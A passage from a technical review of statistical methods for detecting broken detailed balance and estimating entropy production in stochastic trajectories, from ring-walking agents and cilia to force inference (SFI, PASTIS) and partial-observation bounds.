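All spanning trees give the same answer with unlimited data, but not with a finite record. Biddle simulated a protein that pumps molecules through a cell membrane and analysed three trajectories with two sets of loops. Estimates from one set converged quickly in all three, while those from the other had not converged by the end of the simulation.

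Biddle estimates each loop sum from the number of times the agent completes the loop in each direction. If we ignore the steps on which it stays in place, the ring agent completes about 195 clockwise laps and 42 anticlockwise ones from a given starting room in 3,000 steps. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.53, as before. This estimate is noisier because complete laps are rarer than single moves, but it requires only the order of the states and can still work when the observer cannot tell some of them apart. It also works when averaged over many short runs, whereas the currents still need a record long enough for them to settle.

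Testing 36 loops at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms for a balanced agent. The simplest correction divides the level by 36, which raises the threshold from $z = 1.96$ to about 3.2. Testing the total entropy production instead avoids multiple tests, but its estimate is almost never zero, even for a balanced agent. If such an agent has $K$ independent loops and plenty of data on every link, the estimate after $n$ steps averages about $2K/n$ nats per step. With 36 loops and 3,000 steps that is 0.024, about a quarter of the ring agent's true entropy production.

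The analyst can deal with both problems by comparing the data with *surrogates*, artificial records that obey detailed balance but otherwise resemble the real one. A simple recipe averages the traffic in the two directions:

$$P^*_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij} + N_{ji}}{\sum_k (N_{ik} + N_{ki})}.$$

For the ring agent, this gives a probability of 0.4 of moving in each direction and 0.2 of staying. The analyst then simulates, say, 999 records of the original length and computes the same statistic for each, such as the largest loop sum in units of its standard error. If four simulated records reach the value in the real data, the p-value is $(4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005$. Because the statistic is the maximum over all loops, it needs no further correction for testing many loops.

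This recipe suits a long record of a settled, memoryless agent. For short runs from chosen starting states, the analyst should instead fit the best balanced model to the transition probabilities and simulate from the same starts. With many independent runs of a settled agent, the analyst can also toss a coin for each run and reverse the run in time on heads. If the agent is reversible, the reversed runs are statistically the same as the originals, even if the agent has memory. Ten runs give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002.

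### Flagella and cilia

Biophysicists first used this kind of counting on living cells in *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems* (Battle, Broedersz and colleagues, 2016). They studied flagella and primary cilia to find out whether the lack of equilibrium among a cell's molecules also shows in movements large enough to film.

Their method, *probability flux analysis*, turns continuous motion into discrete states. The analyst describes the shape in each video frame with a few numbers, which form the axes of a space, and divides that space into equal boxes. Each frame then falls into one box. Gnesotto and colleagues set out the remaining steps:

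- The fraction of time spent in a box estimates its probability, and the net number of crossings per unit of time estimates the flow through each side.
- If the motion skips a box between two frames, the analyst fills in the missing crossing by interpolation. The interpolation must treat past and future alike, since otherwise it could create an arrow of time.
- Averaging the flows through opposite sides of a box gives an arrow for the current there, and the bootstrap gives an ellipse around the arrow's tip for its error.

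They tested the method on a simulation of the two spring-coupled beads mentioned earlier. With one bead at five times the temperature of the other, the estimated currents circulated as theory predicts, and one component of the estimate was on average 1.02 standard errors from the exact value. With equal temperatures, the average was 0.95. Accurate error bars would give about 0.8, so theirs were probably a little too narrow.

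The flagella had been separated from cells of *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga. Battle and colleagues described each flagellum's shape as a sum of the bending patterns of an elastic rod and tracked the amounts of the first three patterns. A flagellum beats visibly, so it served as a test with a known answer, and the analysis found the expected circulating current in the three-dimensional space of these amounts.

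The primary cilia grew on dog kidney cells, and their trajectories circulate in the plane of angle and curvature. The circulation exceeded the error bars, even though the motion is hard to tell from random jitter by eye, as Broedersz, Battle and Fakhri note in *Large-scale violation of detailed balance in biological systems*. A cilium wanders irregularly and goes round one way somewhat more often than the other, so the description of the motion as cyclical in NWO-I's *Researchers find that the equilibrium of living cells is unsteady* (2016), a news item from a Dutch research funder, is true only on average.

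Regular circling produces a current only if one direction is more common than the other. *Methods and Measures for Investigating Microscale Motility* (Bondoc-Naumovitz, Laeverenz-Schlogelhofer and colleagues, 2023) presents an analysis of single *Chlamydomonas* cells swimming inside droplets 40 micrometres wide, where the currents revealed a preferred direction.

### Splitting a flow into a gradient and a circulation

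When some loop sums are not zero, one can still ask how much of the behavior a single objective could explain. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues answer this with a decomposition of flows on a graph. Give each link the number

$$X_{ij} = \tfrac12 \log\frac{q_{ij}}{q_{ji}},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the rate of moves from $i$ to $j$, estimated as the number of moves divided by the time spent in $i$. Then find the function $f$ on the states whose differences come closest to these numbers, by minimising

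$$\sum_{\text{links}} \left(f_j - f_i - X_{ij}\right)^2.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly even for large graphs. The differences $f_j - f_i$ form the gradient part, which sums to zero round every loop. The remainder is the circulating part. Its inflow equals its outflow at each state, and it is zero everywhere exactly when detailed balance holds.

Suppose a single loop of three states has $X_{AB} = 1$, $X_{BC} = 1$ and $X_{CA} = -0.5$. These sum to 1.5, and least squares spreads that total evenly, so the circulating part is 0.5 on every link. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$, which are the differences of the function $f(A) = 0$, $f(B) = 0.5$, $f(C) = 1$.

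To summarise the result, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues use the circulating share

$$\frac{\lVert X_{\text{circ}}\rVert}{\lVert X_{\text{circ}}\rVert + \lVert X_{\text{grad}}\rVert},$$

where $\lVert X\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all links. In the example it is $0.87/(0.87 + 1.22) \approx 0.41$. The share does not measure how strong the rotation is. For the ring agent the best $f$ is flat and the share is 1, and it would still be 1 if the probabilities were 0.41 and 0.39, when the agent would hardly rotate at all.

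For continuous data, they pick 250 well-spread points from the trajectories, join them into a mesh of triangles and treat each triangle as a state. They tested the method on four simulated systems, each with 500 trajectories of 10,000 readings: a noisy spiral, a noisy circular orbit, an oscillator with a lopsided cycle and a chaotic system in three dimensions. In all four, the circulating share rose as they increased the rotation. For the spiral and the circular orbit, they could compute the exact share, and the estimates rose with it but did not match it. For instance, with a pull of strength 2 and a sideways push of strength 4, the exact share was 0.652, and the estimates slowly rose toward it as the trajectories grew longer.

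Running the spiral backwards should flip the sign of the circulating part on every link. The correlation between the forward and backward values was $-0.40$, where perfect estimates would give $-1$. The share is therefore better suited to comparing similar systems than to locating the rotation on particular links.

### Red blood cells and heartbeats

The membrane of a living red blood cell flickers, partly because of heat and partly because the cell burns fuel. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues analysed recordings of five healthy cells and one "passive" cell that had run out of ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy. Each cell had 512 recordings, which tracked single points on the membrane for five seconds at 2,000 frames per second. All five healthy cells had a higher circulating share than the passive one, with $p < 0.0001$ in each comparison.

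That p-value overstates the evidence because it comes from a t-test that treats the 100 bootstrap samples per cell as separate observations. All the samples reuse the same recordings, so drawing 1,000 of them would have made the p-value even smaller without adding any data. There was also only one passive cell, so the difference could be due to something else peculiar to that cell rather than its lack of fuel.

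Another difficulty is that the scrambled control records still had a circulating share, even though putting the readings in random order removes any arrow of time. The healthy cells had a larger share than the scrambled records, and the passive cell had a smaller one. Noise alone should produce a share above zero, because a large mesh of triangles has about twice as many independent loops as states. If the link values were independent random numbers of equal size, the share would be about 0.59. Scrambling also changes how often the record crosses each border, and therefore the amount of noise, so balanced surrogates with the original amount of traffic would have been a better control.

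The most serious problem lies in the choice of state. The microscope recorded a single number $x$, and a single number cannot circulate, so Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues paired each reading with the one 998 frames later. This makes a plane with axes $x(t)$ and $x(t + \tau)$, in which even a reversible process goes round. Let $C(\tau)$ be the average of $x(t)\,x(t + \tau)$, with $x$ measured from its mean. The average rotation in the plane is

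$$\left\langle x(t)\,\frac{dx(t+\tau)}{dt} - x(t+\tau)\,\frac{dx(t)}{dt} \right\rangle = 2\,\frac{dC}{d\tau},$$

which is zero only where $C$ is flat. They chose the delay at which $C$ typically first falls to zero, and there it is usually still sloping. The second coordinate does now what the first will do half a second later, and this lag produces a loop in the same way as a running average does. The difference between the cells may well be real, since an earlier study of the same recordings measured less entropy production in the passive cell, but a circulation in this plane does not by itself show that the flickering is irreversible.

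The heartbeat data consisted of 4,046 normal beats and 4,046 beats from patients who had had a heart attack, each recorded as 188 voltage readings. The normal beats had a higher circulating share than both the patients' beats and their own scrambled versions. The patients' beats did not differ from their scrambled versions. The same concern about delayed coordinates applies here, and each record covers just one beat, which is far from a stationary process. The two groups were also easy to tell apart without any physics, since a small neural network classified both the cells and the heartbeats perfectly from summary statistics such as the mean and the standard deviation, which ignore the order of the readings.

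### Animal behavior

Zoologists can now use software to divide hours of animal video into short, recurring movements, such as sniffing or turning, called syllables. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, propose detailed balance as the null hypothesis for sequences of syllables. They describe an animal whose behavior satisfies detailed balance as the least sequence-like possible, because its syllables would look equally natural in forward or reverse order.

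Vastola and Rajan applied the idea to a model that another team had fitted to mice moving freely in an open arena. In that model, a mouse is always in one of five hidden states (grooming, two kinds of exploratory locomotion, local investigation and social engagement), and each state has its own transition rates between syllables. They computed the entropy production in each state. All five values were above zero, and the value for social engagement was about double the others.

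They report no error bars and no comparison with balanced surrogates. Estimates from finite data are almost always above zero, so the five positive values alone are weak evidence of irreversibility, although it would be surprising if mouse behavior were reversible. The contrast between social engagement and the other states is more interesting, but it could also partly reflect differences in how much data went into each part of the model.

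The choice of syllables also affects the answer. Sorting everything a mouse does into "active" and "inactive" leaves only two states, so the behavior is balanced by construction. Vastola and Rajan expect a very fine division to lead to the opposite conclusion, and they suggest reporting results at several levels of detail.

Looking at variables one at a time can also hide a loop. Suppose an animal is either hungry or fed, and either resting or foraging. It gets hungry while resting, goes out to forage, eats until it is fed, and returns to rest. Hunger and activity each alternate between two values, so each passes the test on its own, but the pair fails because it goes through its four combinations in only one direction.

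Vastola and Rajan treat a failed test as a sign of organised behavior. Their example is a courting male fruit fly, which turns toward a female, taps her, extends a wing and then sings. The sequence would look absurd in reverse, yet its goal is obvious. As with the walker who carries water, the recorded states form a loop only because they leave out progress toward the goal.

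## Continuous states: estimating the force field and its rotating part

When the state is a list of numbers, sorting it into boxes and counting crossings uses the data poorly, because each box gets only a few visits. Frishman and Ronceray's *Stochastic Force Inference* (SFI) instead fits one smooth formula for the drift to the whole record. The analyst can differentiate this formula to get the curl, and can estimate the current and the entropy production from the same record.

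### From a trajectory to a drift and a current

Suppose a record of total length $\tau$ has readings $x(t_n)$ at intervals of $\Delta t$, and write $\Delta x(t_n) = x(t_{n+1}) - x(t_n)$. If the noise is the same everywhere, the method has six steps:

1. Choose a *basis*, a short list of functions from which to build the drift, such as $1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each function needs one coefficient for each component of the drift, so three functions in two dimensions give $N = 6$ coefficients.
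2. Combine these functions into new ones, $c_\alpha$, that are uncorrelated along the record and have an average square of 1. Each coefficient is then a simple average.
3. Regress the displacements on the functions, evaluated at the start of each step, to estimate the drift:

$$\hat f_{i\alpha} = \frac1\tau \sum_n \Delta x_i(t_n)\, c_\alpha\bigl(x(t_n)\bigr), \qquad \hat f_i(x) = \sum_\alpha \hat f_{i\alpha}\, c_\alpha(x).$$

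4. Repeat the calculation with the functions evaluated at the midpoint of each step. This estimates the current velocity $v = J/p$:

$$\hat v_{i\alpha} = \frac1\tau \sum_n \Delta x_i(t_n)\, c_\alpha\!\left(\frac{x(t_n) + x(t_{n+1})}{2}\right).$$

5. Estimate the diffusion matrix as the average of $\Delta x_i \Delta x_j / 2\Delta t$.
6. Differentiate $\hat f$ to get the curl, and estimate the entropy production as $\hat e_p = \sum_{i,j,\alpha} (D^{-1})_{ij}\, \hat v_{i\alpha} \hat v_{j\alpha}$.

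The estimates of the drift and the current velocity differ only in where on each step the analyst evaluates the functions. Suppose a walker is east of the summit of a round hill. The next step leads west on average, back toward the summit, and this is the drift. The step that brought the walker there led east on average. A midpoint average weights both steps equally, so they cancel and leave only the net flow. Under detailed balance there is no net flow, so $\hat v$ differs from zero only by chance, whatever basis the analyst chose.

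### How much information a record carries

Frishman and Ronceray treat a trajectory as a noisy message about the drift. The message carries information at an average rate of

$$C = \tfrac14 \left\langle f \cdot D^{-1} f \right\rangle$$

nats per unit of time, so the whole record carries $I = C\tau$. To resolve the drift, the record must carry more nats than there are coefficients, and the squared relative error of the fitted drift is then about $N/2I$. The analyst can estimate $I$ by putting $\hat f$ into the formula. If there is no drift at all, this estimate averages $N/2$, which gives a predicted relative error of 1 and so warns the analyst that the fit contains only noise.

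In a two-dimensional example, a simulated particle had a linear drift toward a centre, and the fitted drift had six coefficients. The trajectory carried 27.6 bits, or 19.1 nats, so the predicted squared error was $6/(2 \times 19.1) \approx 0.16$. The actual value was 0.15, close to the prediction, which means the fitted drift was off by about 39% of its typical size. The fit is accurate enough to show the pull toward the centre, but a faint rotation could easily go unnoticed.

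Frishman and Ronceray show that the information rate $C$ satisfies $4C = e_p + G$, where $e_p$ is the entropy production and $G$ is the *inflow rate*, the average rate at which the drift draws nearby states together. Entropy production therefore never exceeds four times the information rate, and an agent that climbs a hill without circling still provides information through $G$.

### The noisy spiral

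For the walker with a steady sideways push, with $w = 0.5$, a pull of 1 toward the summit and $D = 1$ in each direction, the true entropy production is $2w^2 = 0.5$ per unit of time. The inflow rate is 2, so $C = (0.5 + 2)/4 = 0.625$, and only a fifth of the information comes from the rotation.

Frishman and Ronceray's estimate of the entropy production comes with a bias and an approximate error:

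$$\hat e_p \approx e_p + \frac{2N}{\tau} \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\hat e_p}{\tau} + \left(\frac{2N}{\tau}\right)^2}.$$

With six coefficients, this gives:

| Length of run | Information (nats) | Squared relative error of drift | Bias of $\hat e_p$ | Error of $\hat e_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.5 | 0.048 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 625 | 0.0048 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

They describe the error formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but we can be more exact for the spiral. The midpoint sums of $x_1\Delta x_2$ and $x_2\Delta x_1$ add up to the change in $x_1x_2$ between the first and last readings, so their total hardly fluctuates however long the run is. Only their difference, which measures the rotation, accumulates noise. The actual bias is therefore about $2/\tau$, or 0.02 for the shorter run, so subtracting 0.12 would remove too much. The scatter between runs is larger than the formula predicts,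 about 0.2 for the shorter run and 0.06 for the longer one, partly because the entropy a walker actually produces varies from run to run.

For a simple linear drift, the analyst can also test the rotation directly. du Buisson, Mnyulwa and Touchette (2023), in *Large deviations of the stochastic area for linear diffusions*, study the average area that a trajectory sweeps out per unit of time,

$$A = \frac{1}{2\tau}\int \left(x_1\,dx_2 - x_2\,dx_1\right),$$

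counting anticlockwise motion as positive. They show that a linear process in two variables is reversible exactly when the long-run value of $A$ is zero, and they derive the variance that an analyst needs for the error bar. For the spiral the long-run value is $w$ and the variance is $(1 + w^2)/\tau$, so a run of length 100, about eight laps, gives $0.50 \pm 0.11$. Without the sideways push, $A$ would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, so this result is about five standard deviations away from what a reversible walker would produce.

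### Testing for a gradient

A more general test fits the drift twice. The restricted fit allows only gradients, so the analyst picks candidate terms $\phi_k$ for the objective, such as $x_1$, $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$, and writes the drift as $\sum_k a_k \nabla\phi_k$. The unrestricted fit allows any drift that the same kind of terms can produce. For a linear drift in two variables, the restricted fit has 5 coefficients and the unrestricted fit has 6, because in a gradient the coefficient on $x_2$ in $f_1$ must equal the coefficient on $x_1$ in $f_2$. The counts are 9 and 12 for a quadratic drift in two variables, and 65 and 110 for a linear drift in ten variables.

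The log-likelihood of a drift $f$ is, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal L(f) = -\frac{\tau}{4}\left\langle \left(\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - f\right)\cdot D^{-1}\left(\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - f\right)\right\rangle.$$

The unrestricted fit always has the higher likelihood because it has more freedom. If the true drift is a gradient that the restricted fit can represent, then by Wilks' theorem twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution in a long record, with one degree of freedom per extra coefficient. The spiral has one extra coefficient, so the 5% threshold is 3.84. The rotation adds $\tau w^2/2$ nats on average, so twice the gain is about 25 for a run of length 100. A run of 42 time units, a little over three laps, would be enough to reject a gradient nine times out of ten.

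In simulations for *Adaptive test for ergodic diffusions plus noise* (2018), a similar test of one drift coefficient rejected a true null hypothesis 5.45% of the time at the 5% level, even though the readings had measurement error. When a record is short or the fit has many coefficients, it is safer to compare the gain with the gains in surrogates simulated from the restricted fit.

When the noise is unequal, the analyst has to choose between fitting $\nabla\phi_k$, which tests for an exact gradient in the chosen units, and fitting $D\nabla\phi_k$, which tests for the absence of a net current.

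### How a poor basis hides or invents rotation

Suppose a walker on the round hill circles anticlockwise near the summit and clockwise further out:

$$f = (-x_1, -x_2) + \left(1 - \tfrac14 r^2\right)(-x_2,\, x_1).$$

With $D = 1$, the rotation reverses direction at $r = 2$ from the summit, and the entropy production is 1 per unit time, twice that of the spiral. A linear basis detects no rotation, even with an infinitely long record, because the two directions cancel in the average, but a basis with cubic terms would detect it.

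The choice of basis functions can also create a false curl. For example, the hill of the Brownian gyrator has the gradient $(-2x_1 - x_2,\; -x_1 - 2x_2)$. Suppose the analyst lets $f_1$ depend on both variables but $f_2$ only on $x_2$. With noise $D = 1$ in both variables, the best fit is $(-2x_1 - x_2,\; -1.5x_2)$, which has a curl of 1. Using the same basis functions for every component removes this error but isn't always enough. Frishman and Ronceray point out that projecting the slope of $\log p$ onto a finite basis generally doesn't give a gradient, even though the true slope is one.

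In both of these cases the current velocity $\hat v$ would still tend to zero, because there is no current to project. A poor basis can therefore cause the analyst to miss a real curl or a real current, but it can produce only a false curl, not a false current. If the restricted fit is poor while $\hat v$ is consistent with zero, the analyst should suspect the basis before concluding that the agent has no objective.

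Enlarging the basis reduces these errors but adds coefficients to estimate. Frishman and Ronceray suggest choosing the basis that maximises the estimated information minus the error in that estimate, $\hat I - \sqrt{2\hat I + N^2/4}$. In their simulations of two nonlinear systems, this rule gave a basis close to the best size, which grew with the length of the record.

### Choosing terms with PASTIS

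An analyst who doesn't know the form of the drift might start with a library of a hundred candidate terms and keep the useful ones. A standard rule, Akaike's information criterion (AIC), keeps a term if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Gerardos and Ronceray (2025) explain in *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics* why this rule keeps too many terms. By Wilks' theorem, a superfluous term has a 15.7% chance of being kept, no matter how long the record is. With eight independent superfluous terms, the chance of keeping at least one is about 75%.

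Their own criterion, PASTIS (Parsimonious Stochastic Inference), takes the size of the library into account. It picks the set of terms that maximises

$$I - n\log\frac{n_0}{p},$$

where $I$ is the gain in log-likelihood over a model with no drift, $n$ is the number of terms in the set, $n_0$ is the number in the library, and $p$ is roughly the chance of accepting a superfluous term. They use $p = 0.001$. With 100 candidates, a term then has to add 11.5 nats to earn its place.

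Gerardos and Ronceray tested PASTIS on four simulated systems: the chaotic Lorenz model with noise, a ten-dimensional linear system, an ecosystem of competing species and a chemical reaction that forms spatial patterns. They counted how often each method recovered exactly the terms that had generated the data. With enough data, PASTIS did so more than 99.9% of the time, while AIC and cross-validation still included extra terms. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty grows with the length of the record, also recovered the right model but needed much more data. SINDy, a popular method designed for systems without noise, worked well only when the noise was weak.

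Those tests favour methods that look for an exact answer, since the library always contained one. In two further tests, the true drift was not a combination of the available terms. PASTIS chose smaller models than its competitors and predicted about as well, although BIC was slightly more accurate for medium-length records.

A strict criterion keeps out false terms well, but it isn't designed to test for rotation. For the spiral with six candidate terms, the penalty is $\log 6{,}000 \approx 8.7$ nats per term. In a run of length 100, the two terms that make up the rotation add only 6 or 7 nats each on average. PASTIS would drop both terms in more than half of such runs and keep only one in roughly four out of ten, although a direct test would find the rotation at about five standard errors. On a hill with a slanting ridge, dropping one of two matching terms would create a false curl. It is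 better to use PASTIS to choose terms for the objective and then test the rotation separately.

### The driven optical trap

Optical tweezers hold a microscopic bead in a focused beam of light. The light pulls the bead toward the focus, but it also scatters off the bead and pushes it slightly in a circle, and this push is not the gradient of any potential. *Measuring dissipation*, a tutorial for the SFI software package, simulates such a bead with the equations of the noisy spiral. The pull is 1, the sideways push is 0.3 and $D = 0.5$, so the exact entropy production is $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$ per unit of time. The record has 320,000 readings over 3,200 time units, during which the bead makes about 150 laps.

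The distribution of positions did not reveal the push, as with the hill walker. Of 12 candidate linear and quadratic terms, PASTIS kept the four that had generated the data. The fitted pull was 1.01, the fitted push was 0.301, and the estimated entropy production was $0.174 \pm 0.011$.

The developers also fitted the bead's motion as the gradient of an energy plus a rotation. Setting the rotation to zero gives a gradient-only fit, so testing whether the rotation is zero tests for a gradient. The estimated rotation was $0.294 \pm 0.018$, more than 16 standard errors from zero. The model also allowed the trap to be steeper or shallower far from the centre than a simple bowl, and the coefficient for this was $0.018 \pm 0.014$, consistent with the true value of zero.

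For a bead without the push, the estimated entropy production was 0.0003. The nominal bias was 0.0025, but the exact calculation for a linear drift gives $2/3{,}200 \approx 0.0006$, which is closer to the estimate. The nominal figure therefore makes weak rotation look harder to detect than it is. A push of 0.1 produces 0.02 units of entropy per unit of time. At that strength, the estimate was indistinguishable from the nominal bias in runs shorter than about 1,000 time units, but runs of a few thousand were long enough to tell them apart. Halving the push divides the entropy production by four, so detecting it takes a record four times as long.

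The example shows that the formulas recover the right numbers when the model fits. It can't show whether an analyst's choice of variables, basis and noise suits a real agent, because its data came from the same kind of model.

### Measurement errors and inertia

If each reading contains an independent error, the ordinary estimate of the drift can be badly wrong. A reading that is too far east makes the next step appear to lead west, which looks like a pull toward the centre. For the spiral with 100 readings per unit of time, an error of 0.1 in each coordinate roughly doubles the apparent pull, and more frequent readings increase this bias. Errors that are larger in one coordinate than in another can also create a false curl if the coordinates are correlated.

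The midpoint average doesn't have this problem, because the errors at the two ends of a step cancel on average. Frishman and Ronceray therefore compute $\hat v$ first, then get the drift by adding $D$ times an estimate of the slope of $\log p$, which does not depend on the order of the readings. The diffusion matrix also needs a correction. An error in one reading lengthens one step and shortens the next, so the correlation between successive steps can be used to estimate how much of the apparent noise comes from measurement. Gerardos and Ronceray adapted PASTIS in a similar way, and made a separate version for readings that are far apart. They write that correcting for measurement error and widely spaced readings at the same time remains a substantial challenge.

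Systems with inertia are harder still, because their noise acts on the velocity, which the observer usually has to calculate from positions. Ronceray notes that the same equations can describe migrating cells, which have no real inertia but tend to keep moving in the same direction. Suppose friction $\gamma$ slows a particle while random kicks change its velocity, and the analyst estimates the velocity by dividing each displacement by $\Delta t$. A kick between two readings affects both the estimated velocity and the next change in it, so regressing the change on the velocity gives a friction of $\tfrac23\gamma$, however short the interval.

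Ronceray and his colleagues developed an extension, Underdamped Langevin Inference, that corrects for this effect and for measurement errors, and the software package now includes a version for systems with inertia. Still, *Correcting systematic parametrization errors in underdamped Langevin models of molecular dynamics trajectories* (2025) describes fitting these models as significantly more complex than fitting ones without inertia. The analyst also has to treat velocity as odd under time reversal and check whether the position-dependent part of the force is a gradient.

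### Noise that varies from place to place

An agent may explore widely in some states and hardly at all in others, in which case $D$ depends on $x$. Regressing $\Delta x_i\Delta x_j/2\Delta t$ on the basis functions gives an estimate of $D(x)$. When $D$ depends on $x$, the drift also includes the term $\sum_j \partial D_{ij}/\partial x_j$, called the *spurious drift*, which can have a curl even when nothing circulates.

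In *And yet it moves*, Ronceray (2026) demonstrates this with simulated particles in a liquid crystal, which diffuse more easily along the direction the molecules point. If the molecules form a spiral, a particle moving outward tends to turn clockwise, and one moving inward tends to turn anticlockwise. Particles near the centre mostly move outward next, so the estimated drift there points clockwise. If this drift were the particles' velocity, they would make more than 80 clockwise turns per recording, but on average they made none. The estimated drift also points clockwise when the recording is played backwards, whereas a real rotation would reverse.

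Estimating the drift accurately and combining it with an accurate average of $D$ does not help either. In Ronceray's simulations, a model built this way circulates and produces entropy, although the data came from a system in equilibrium. Such a model can also understate real rotation. When Ronceray added a real rotation that cancelled the apparent one, the particles turned at 2.7 radians per unit of time, but the model turned at only 0.3.

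His solution is to calculate the spurious drift from quantities that the analyst can measure separately:

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial D_{ij}}{\partial x_j} = f_i - v_i - \sum_j D_{ij}\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_j}.$$

The right-hand side contains the drift, the midpoint velocity and the slope of $\log p$, so the analyst doesn't need to differentiate a noisy estimate of $D$. A model built with this correction turned at 2.6 radians per unit of time, close to the true value. Ronceray recommends testing for a current with midpoint averages rather than the curl of the drift. An analyst using the restricted fit should subtract the spurious drift and fit $D(x)\nabla\phi_k$ to the rest.

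The correction also matters for reconstructing an objective. Ronceray reanalysed a film of about 2,300 microscopic spheres that attract each other at short range. The estimated depth of the attraction was 0.6 times the thermal energy when the noise was assumed constant, and 2.5 times with the corrected method. The corrected value agreed with an independent estimate based on how often the spheres were close together.

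*Statistical Tests for Force Inference in Heterogeneous Environments* (2019) treats the same problem as a choice between two models of a trajectory. In one, varying noise accounts for all of the drift, and in the other, a real force also contributes. The test compares how probable the data are under each model, after averaging over the unknown parameters. A positive result is evidence of a force but not of rotation, because the force may have a potential.

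### Many variables

The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables. A linear drift in ten variables has 110 coefficients and a quadratic one has 660, and the record must contain more nats of information than there are coefficients to fit. Dividing the space into boxes is even less practical, since splitting each of ten variables into just five ranges gives nearly ten million boxes.

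If the rotation is roughly linear, the analyst can look for it without mapping the whole drift. The rates at which the trajectory sweeps out area in each pair of coordinates form an antisymmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors identify the planes in which the system circulates. Frishman and Ronceray tested this on a short simulated trajectory in six dimensions, with rotation in one randomly oriented plane. They identified the plane accurately, and the method still worked when they added large measurement errors.

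Symmetry can reduce the number of coefficients further. In another simulation, Frishman and Ronceray used only 25 frames of 25 self-propelled particles repelling one another inside a trap. They assumed that all the particles followed the same rules, so they could fit one formula for the trap, one for self-propulsion and one for the force between any two particles. They recovered all three kinds of force because every particle in every frame provided evidence about the same few coefficients. An evaluator who records many copies of one AI agent working together could pool data from all the copies in the same way, provided that the copies respond alike.

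## When no current is visible: measuring the arrow of time from partial data

Suppose an agent walks clockwise round a ring of six rooms, but only two of them, A and B, have cameras. The agent takes two steps to get from A to B and four to get from B back to A. It makes each trip equally often, so the log shows no net flow between A and B. But playing the log backwards would swap the two travel times, so we can still tell from the timing which way the agent walks.

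If two dark rooms lie on each side, both trips take three steps and the log looks the same forwards and backwards. The log keeps this symmetry even if the agent sometimes turns back, however strongly it prefers to go clockwise. Reflecting the ring swaps clockwise and anticlockwise but changes nothing the cameras record, so no analysis of this log can detect the rotation.

### Why partial data give a lower bound

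Call the full trajectory $\gamma$ and the observer's record of it $\Gamma$, and mark reversed versions with a tilde. Many trajectories can produce the same record, so $p(\Gamma)$ is the sum of $p(\gamma)$ over all of them. Suppose also that recording a reversed trajectory gives the same result as reversing the record. Writing $p(\gamma) = p(\Gamma)\,p(\gamma \mid \Gamma)$ then splits the entropy production over a time $T$ into two parts:

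$$e_p = \frac1T\sum_\Gamma p(\Gamma)\log\frac{p(\Gamma)}{p(\tilde\Gamma)} \;+\; \frac1T\sum_\Gamma p(\Gamma)\sum_{\gamma\in\Gamma} p(\gamma\mid\Gamma)\log\frac{p(\gamma\mid\Gamma)}{p(\tilde\gamma\mid\tilde\Gamma)}.$$

Both parts are built from *Kullback–Leibler divergences*. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of two sets of probabilities, and it is never negative. The left part compares records with their reversals, so an observer can estimate it. The right part compares the hidden details. Because the right part cannot be negative, the left part is a lower bound on the whole.

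*Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories* (Seifert, 2025) reviews the methods that use this and related bounds. These methods assume that the process is memoryless at some deeper level, which the observer doesn't need to see.

A reliably positive value shows that the full process violates detailed balance, including the parts nobody recorded. A value near zero is inconclusive, because all the rotation may be in the hidden part, as with the evenly spaced cameras. Neither result settles whether the agent steadily ascends an objective. For example, the hill walker with the sideways push would also give a positive value.

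The condition about reversing the record fails for labels that depend on the past, such as the last milestone reached. Seifert notes that if the milestones are groups of detailed states, keeping the order of the milestones and discarding the times between them restores the bound.

### Longer sequences

The most direct approach is to count short sequences of labels and compare each with its mirror image:

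$$D_k = \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_k} p(a_1,\dots,a_k)\,\log\frac{p(a_1,\dots,a_k)}{p(a_k,\dots,a_1)}.$$

Once $k$ is large enough, the irreversibility per step is $D_{k+1} - D_k$, the amount that one more reading adds. If the labels have no memory, pairs of readings are enough.

With only two labels, pairs and triples of readings can never reveal a direction. Suppose the log contains only the colours of the rooms. Changes from white to black alternate with changes from black to white, so the two pairs are equally frequent. The triple white-white-black marks the end of a white stretch of two or more readings, and black-white-white marks the beginning of one, so these are also equally frequent. Sequences of four can reveal a direction. If the six rooms are white, white, black, white, black and black in clockwise order, an agent that always goes clockwise produces white-white-black-white on every lap,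 but never the reverse, white-black-white-white.

Seifert also describes a method by Skinner and Dunkel, who search for the memoryless model that produces the least entropy while matching the observed rates of single moves and of two moves in a row. The true process must produce at least that much entropy, so this minimum is a lower bound. On several sets of real data, it was a much better bound than the one from counting single moves.

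### Waiting times

A sensor that covers only part of a loop can sometimes measure all of its entropy production. For example, the ring agent that goes clockwise with probability 0.5 and anticlockwise with probability 0.3 produces about 0.10 nats per step. If a sensor records only the direction of each crossing at one doorway, a clockwise crossing is followed by another clockwise crossing with probability 0.460, and an anticlockwise crossing by another anticlockwise one with probability 0.099. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.53, which is the loop sum, and multiplying it by the net current of 0.067 gives the full 0.10. According to Seifert, this works for any memoryless process with a single loop, and for more complicated ones if the sensor covers at least one link of every independent loop.

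When the sensor misses some loops, the time between events can reveal irreversibility that their order does not. In *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents*, Martínez, Bisker and colleagues (2019) simulated a four-state network whose observer can distinguish states 1 and 2 but sees the other two as a single hidden state $H$. They adjusted a force on the link between 1 and 2 until the net current there vanished. Two earlier estimates of entropy production based on that current then gave zero, although the process was still producing entropy.

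Their own estimate compares how long the system stays in $H$ on the way from 1 to 2 with how long it stays there on the way from 2 to 1:

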